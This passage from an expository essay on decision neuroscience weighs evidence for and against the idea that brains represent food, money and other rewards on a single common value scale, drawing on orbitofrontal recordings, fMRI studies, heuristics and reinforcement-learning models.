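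Rolls's stronger claim is that the brain never converts its separate signals for amounts of food and water into a single signal for value. A circuit could compare the strengths of two signals while keeping track of which reward each represents, so comparison doesn't require this conversion. To test whether the brain does it anyway, an experimenter would have to look for neurons that respond equally to equally attractive amounts of food and water, and whose activity doesn't reveal which of the two the animal is about to get.

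## Whether brains compute a common value

Researchers have found neurons much like these in the *orbitofrontal cortex*, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recording from single neurons there while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three times as much to it as a drop of apple. An experimenter can then check whether a neuron's firing varies with this value or just with the number of drops.

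Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three groups of neurons:

- *Offer value* cells respond to the value of one particular juice on offer. A grape cell fires more for two drops of grape than for one, however much apple juice is available.
- *Chosen value* cells respond to the value of whatever the monkey chooses. Such a cell fires about equally for one drop of grape and three of apple.
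- *Taste* cells respond to which juice the monkey chooses, whatever the amount.

The chosen value cells pass the test, at least for two juices. But they signal the value of the option the monkey has selected, so they may reflect the result of the choice instead of guiding it. The offer value cells are thought to provide the main input to the choice, and each responds to only one juice, much as Rolls would expect.

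Grape cells and apple cells don't share a fixed scale because of *range adaptation*, which makes an offer value cell less sensitive when the range of offers is wider. Suppose grape offers go up to 2 drops, apple offers go up to 6, and the largest offer of each juice raises the firing rate of its cells by 10 spikes a second. One drop of grape and three drops of apple then each raise the rate by 5. If apple offers now go up to 12 drops, three drops of apple raise it by only 2.5. A monkey that compared the firing rates directly would then demand six drops of apple for one of grape, instead of three.

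*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) found that real monkeys kept the same preferences when the range of offers changed, so a later part of the circuit must correct for the range. The deer that rescaled each channel from its worst option to its best made the mistake that the monkeys avoid. The exchange rate between juices therefore seems to depend not only on the cells' firing rates but also on how the rest of the circuit uses them.

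There is also evidence that the monkeys use these signals. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that weak electrical stimulation of the region disrupted the comparison of values without changing the value of either offer. Other experiments have found a causal link between the offer value cells and choices. For juices, then, there is evidence that the cells carry information about value and that the choice process uses it, which are the two conditions for a represented scale. This evidence doesn't show that a monkey would put juice and safety on the same scale.

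### Levy and Glimcher's test

Human studies have covered a wider range of rewards, mostly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as a rough measure of neural activity. In 2012, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher combined 13 such studies, as described in *The root of all value* (2014), a post on Spurrett's blog that shares its title with their paper. Some studies used only money as a reward, while others included food, drink, relief from pain, a good reputation and the sight of attractive faces. For each study, Levy and Glimcher marked the point where value-related activity peaked. The points lay close together, in a small area near the midline where the orbitofrontal cortex meets the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

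Besides this overlap, Levy and Glimcher required the activity to be equal whenever a person found two different rewards equally desirable. Suppose someone is indifferent between a sandwich and $4. Activity in the area rises by half a unit for each dollar and by 3 units for the sandwich. It increases with both rewards, but $4 produces only 2 units. Someone who chose by this signal would keep the sandwich until the offer passed $6, whereas this person would trade it for anything over $4.

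By 2012, two studies had provided the kind of evidence required. One worked out people's exchange rate between money and time spent looking at attractive faces, and the other used safe and risky choices involving money and food. In both, brain activity corresponded to the exchange rates that people's choices implied. Levy and Glimcher concluded that the area tracks value on a common scale.

Two studies are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and all 13 involved money. People are used to pricing things, so they may convert food into money when an experimenter asks them to trade the two, but not when they choose between a meal and an evening with a friend. The blog post recommends experiments in which neither reward is money, and suggests testing people who claim to rank one value above any amount of another, since a lexical ordering should produce a sudden jump in brain activity as well as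 in choices.

Another difficulty is that even the smallest block of tissue in a scan contains a huge number of neurons. A block could pass the test without any single neuron responding to value in general, if it held separate neurons for food and money that were equally active for equally desirable amounts. The scans would then fit equally well with Rolls's view that the brain compares scaled rewards while keeping them distinct.

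Later imaging has extended the finding to other kinds of decision. In *Distinct contributions of prefrontal, parietal, and cingulate signals to exploratory decisions* (2026), people could accept what they had or explore in one of two ways, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of the option they were about to choose. A general value signal would produce this pattern, but the study doesn't show that equally good options of different kinds produced equal activity.

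### What else the signals could mean

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Hayden and Niv accept that brains can calculate values when they have to, but doubt that they usually do. Their first objection is that value is closely related to many other things. A large reward attracts attention, makes an animal move more vigorously and leads it to plan a particular action. A neuron that responded only to attention would therefore fire more for better rewards.

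The objection about planned actions doesn't work well against the juice experiments. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that the neurons encoded the same values whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, so they weren't encoding the movement. The neurons might instead encode *which* reward is coming. When an experiment has only three rewards, some neurons that just respond differently to each one will fire in order of value by chance. Hayden and Niv cite an imaging study that measured identity and value separately and found that orbitofrontal activity followed identity.

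*Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes neurons that respond to an odour associated with a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The juice's identity can't explain the weaker response, because the odour still predicts the same juice, which is now worth less to the animal. Attention is harder to rule out, because the animal probably also pays less attention to the odour once it has had enough.

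Hayden and Niv also point out that many of the signals are relative. In recordings from 1999, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found neurons that responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Such a signal doesn't indicate what a reward is worth on its own, and it seems to follow a comparison without showing what was compared. Range adaptation could explain these responses, but Hayden and Niv think it simpler to suppose that the neurons encode a preference between the options. This objection is less serious than it first appears, because the monkeys whose preferences stayed the same when the range changed show that adapting signals can support stable exchange rates.

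Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. Researchers would show a monkey two images together, each promising 0.1 millilitres of juice, and compare the neural response with the response to a single image promising 0.2 millilitres. Neurons that encode value should respond the same way in both cases because the total is the same, even though the pair of images is new to the monkey. If the neurons encode the identity of each image instead, there is no reason to expect the responses to match. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had done this.

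This test would be a good way to rule out neurons that encode only which juice is offered, but neurons that encode only the amount of juice would also pass. To test for a common currency, the experimenter would need to offer a combination of different rewards, such as grape and apple juice, and compare the neurons' response with their response to another combination the monkey liked equally. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) shows that artificial networks trained on several choice tasks can learn to choose between bundles of goods by adding up the values of the goods in each. This makes the mechanism more plausible but doesn't show that monkeys use it.

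Hayden and Niv would also like to see neurons whose activity stays the same when an experimenter changes a preference without changing the reward, for example by drawing more attention to one option. Studies have found that activity in these areas does change. A defender of common value could say that the extra attention raised the option's value. Hayden and Niv answer that if value can shift with whatever an animal has just seen or done, it explains nothing beyond what those recent events already explain. This is a fair warning, but the defender's claim would add something if the new value also predicted how the animal would trade the option for other rewards.

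### Comparing one attribute at a time

The alternatives to value need to be specific too. Hayden and Niv's main example is the *priority heuristic*, which Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006 to explain how people choose between gambles. For two gambles that can win money but not lose it, the steps are:

1. Compare the worst results. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the better worst result.
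2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the worst result. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble where it is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger prize.

Given a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, the heuristic picks the certain $3,000 because the worst results, $3,000 and nothing, differ by far more than $400. When the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, the worst result of both is nothing, and its chances, 75% and 80%, are too close to decide. The third step then picks the 20% chance of $4,000.

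Most people agree on which gamble to choose in each pair. These choices violate the independence axiom, because the second pair is the first with only a one-in-four chance of getting to play. No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can therefore describe them, but a procedure with three simple steps can.

The heuristic never converts between money and probability. It also passes the units test, since counting the prizes in cents doesn't change its choices. But it can produce circular preferences. For example, among a 50% chance of $30, a 44% chance of $32 and a 38% chance of $34, neighbouring gambles differ by only 6 percentage points, so the heuristic goes by the larger prize and prefers $32 to $30 and $34 to $32. The first and last differ by 12 points, so it goes by the higher probability and prefers $30 to $34.

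Hayden and Niv rightly say that heuristics can also handle choices between dissimilar goods, but the priority heuristic was designed for gambles over a single good, money. A deer that used something similar for food, water and safety would need a threshold for each and a way to give water higher priority as it became thirstier. It would face the problems with fixed priorities and thresholds that the thicket and orchard examples illustrated.

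Their other example, a swarm of bees choosing a nest site, seems to involve value more than they suggest. The sites differ in about 20 ways, including size, exposure to wind and safety from predators. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and badly, then advertises the site to other bees according to how good it seemed. Scouts recruit supporters for competing sites until one wins, largely through positive feedback. Although no bee evaluates every site and the final choice depends on only some of what matters, each scout turns several features into one signal of quality. Those signals influence which site wins, so the swarm seems to have a crude common currency.

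Chandra Sripada's *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, published in March 2026, is the most detailed recent reply to such arguments. Sripada asks how people come to use one heuristic rather than another. They tend to rely on a few attributes when those are enough for a good choice and to weigh many when they aren't. In a model by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, people learn how well each strategy works on each kind of problem and subtract the cost of the time it takes. If weighing every attribute earns 10 cents more on average but takes extra time worth 15 cents, the heuristic is the better strategy. This model predicted people's strategies better than three simpler models did.

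Sripada concedes that someone who has settled on a heuristic doesn't compare the options by their overall value. The common scale, if there is one, ranks strategies rather than options. This is a substantial concession, because the original claim was about how people compare options such as food, money and safety.

### Inconsistent choices from a common scale

Sripada's argument is stronger for choices that depend on context. Suppose an employer likes two candidates equally, A for personality and B for work ethic, and picks each half the time. Then a third candidate, S, who is much like A, applies. The employer still picks B about half the time, and picks A or S the other half. Walasek and Brown treat such shifts as evidence against a common currency, because with one, the amount of personality that makes up for a lack of work ethic should stay the same whoever else applies.

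A model called *multi-attribute decision field theory* explains the shift using a common scale. The employer's attention moves at random between the two attributes. While it is on work ethic, B gains points over the others, and while it is on personality, A and S both gain. The points accumulate, with some random noise, until one candidate reaches a threshold. B's chances hardly change when S applies, but when attention to personality puts A and S ahead, the noise determines which of them reaches the threshold first.

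In this model, the employer represents value in a common currency, the running total of points, although no fixed set of values describes the employer's choices. Choices must be consistent to fit an as-if scale, but a mechanism that uses a scale can be noisy, distractible and inconsistent. Inconsistent choices therefore count much more against the economists' theory than against the neuroscientists', which makes the neuroscientists' claim harder to refute from behaviour alone. Sripada accepts that defenders of that claim must specify mechanisms and risk being wrong about them.

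### Learning what to do without learning its value

Hayden and Niv propose that brains often learn policies directly. In an *actor-critic* system, the critic learns how much reward to expect from a situation as a whole, and the actor learns how likely to make each action. For the deer with weights of 0.4 on food and 0.6 on water, an evening at the meadow is worth 2.0 and one at the pool 2.4. If the deer starts by going to each half the time, the critic comes to expect 2.2. A visit to the pool brings 0.2 more than that and a visit to the meadow 0.2 less, so the actor makes the pool more and more likely, until the deer always goes there.

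It would also end up always going to the pool if the pool were worth 24, so the actor's final tendencies don't show how much better the pool is. They may not even rank the actions correctly. In Hayden and Niv's example, four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, and the actor may end up always taking the third. The fourth action is just as good, but its weight is zero, the same as the worst action's.

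Sripada replies that the deer still needed a common currency to learn. The numbers 2.0 and 2.4 already combined food and water, and the algorithm used them to adjust the actor. He distinguishes a currency for the learning phase from one for the decision phase, and argues that every reinforcement-learning algorithm uses at least the first. Keeping the signals separate, as dopamine neurons partly do, wouldn't necessarily avoid a common currency. If a food critic and a water critic both adjusted the same actor, the relative sizes of their adjustments would act as an exchange rate.

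Sripada makes a good case for a common scale in learning, but gives up the claim that an animal must represent one when it chooses. Sripada also says the learned policy conveys information about value, because it picks out the actions that maximise value. That standard is too easy to meet, since even the sea slug's hormone meets it by bringing about the better action.

The two accounts predict different behavior when an animal's needs change. A deer that had stored only a policy would keep going to the pool after it stopped being thirsty, until disappointing results changed its tendencies. The rats approached a salt lever as soon as they lacked salt, without needing new results, so a stored policy alone can't explain their behavior.

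Other experiments favour the view that people learn policies, meaning what to do, rather than values. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues taught people about one pair of options that sometimes won money and another pair that sometimes lost it. Suppose one winning option pays 50 cents 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time, while one losing option costs 50 cents 25% of the time and the other 75% of the time. The worse winning option is worth 12.5 cents on average and the better losing option −12.5 cents. When people later chose between options like these two, they tended to pick the one that lost money. Someone who had learned only what to do would make this mistake, because they would have learned to choose the better losing option and avoid the worse winning one.

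Someone who had learned values relative to each pair would do the same, because the winning option is 12.5 cents below its pair's average and the losing option is 12.5 cents above its own. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) separates these explanations. It collected 15 datasets and selected pairs of options that were equal in both absolute and relative value, so value alone would predict no preference between them. People preferred the options they had chosen more often during learning, with a correlation of 0.61, though the plausible range ran from 0.25 to 0.84. They might have chosen an option more often because they overestimated its value, so the study also ran analyses based on estimates of what each person had learned.

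*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (2025) reanalysed several datasets in which people learned from rewards and found no sign of the standard process of gradually learning each action's value. Instead, people seemed to remember briefly which choices had worked. This memory led them to repeat those choices, and repetition built a habit. The habit could therefore lead to good choices without itself recording any value.

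These two studies are the strongest recent evidence against the assumption that learning from reward means learning values. But they don't test how people trade one kind of reward for another. Habit also can't explain how someone chooses between two things for the first time, which is when a common scale would be most useful.

### One currency or several

If the brain has separate systems for planning, habits and reflexes, something has to settle their disagreements. Suppose a planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system selects B without assigning it a value. There is then no number from the habit system to compare with 12. Sripada suggests that the brain instead scores each system by how accurate it has been and how much time and effort it takes, then follows the one with the higher score. He calls this score a meta-level currency.

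Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman tested whether people compare the costs and benefits of planning. Larger rewards led people to plan more only in tasks where planning improved the results, as such a comparison predicts. If people simply planned harder whenever the stakes were high, larger rewards would have increased planning in every task. This is good evidence that people take the benefits of planning into account, though it concerns only two systems, both of which learn about rewards.

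Chastain and Redish (2025), in *Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis*, think it unlikely that a single common currency arbitrates between decision systems. They allow that some systems may have a currency of their own, while others probably don't use one. This is compatible with Kool and colleagues' result, since a brain could weigh planning against habit without putting every reflex and emotional reaction on the same scale. Sripada also has to explain how the brain measures a system's accuracy. If following one system led to more food and following another led to more water, the brain couldn't tell which had done better without an exchange rate between the two.

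Chastain and Redish expect differences between the currencies to show up in behaviour and in brain activity. If each system has its own currency, an animal's exchange rate between the same two goods should depend on which system is in control. With a single currency, the rate should stay the same as long as the animal's needs and information do. An earlier experiment fits the first prediction. Evan Carter and David Redish reported in 2016 that rats valued time differently in a foraging task and in an equivalent task with delayed rewards.

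A similar inconsistency appears in people. *Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making* describes an experiment in which people chose between symbols whose value they had learned from experience and lotteries whose odds the experimenters stated. If people valued both on a single scale, they should usually choose a symbol that had paid off 70% of the time over a lottery with a stated 50% chance of the same prize. In such choices, people gave the learned values too little weight. They may have distrusted their memories, which would be reasonable even with a common scale. An experimenter could check this by measuring people's certainty about each symbol's record and testing whether the bias disappears when they are as sure of it as they are of the stated odds.
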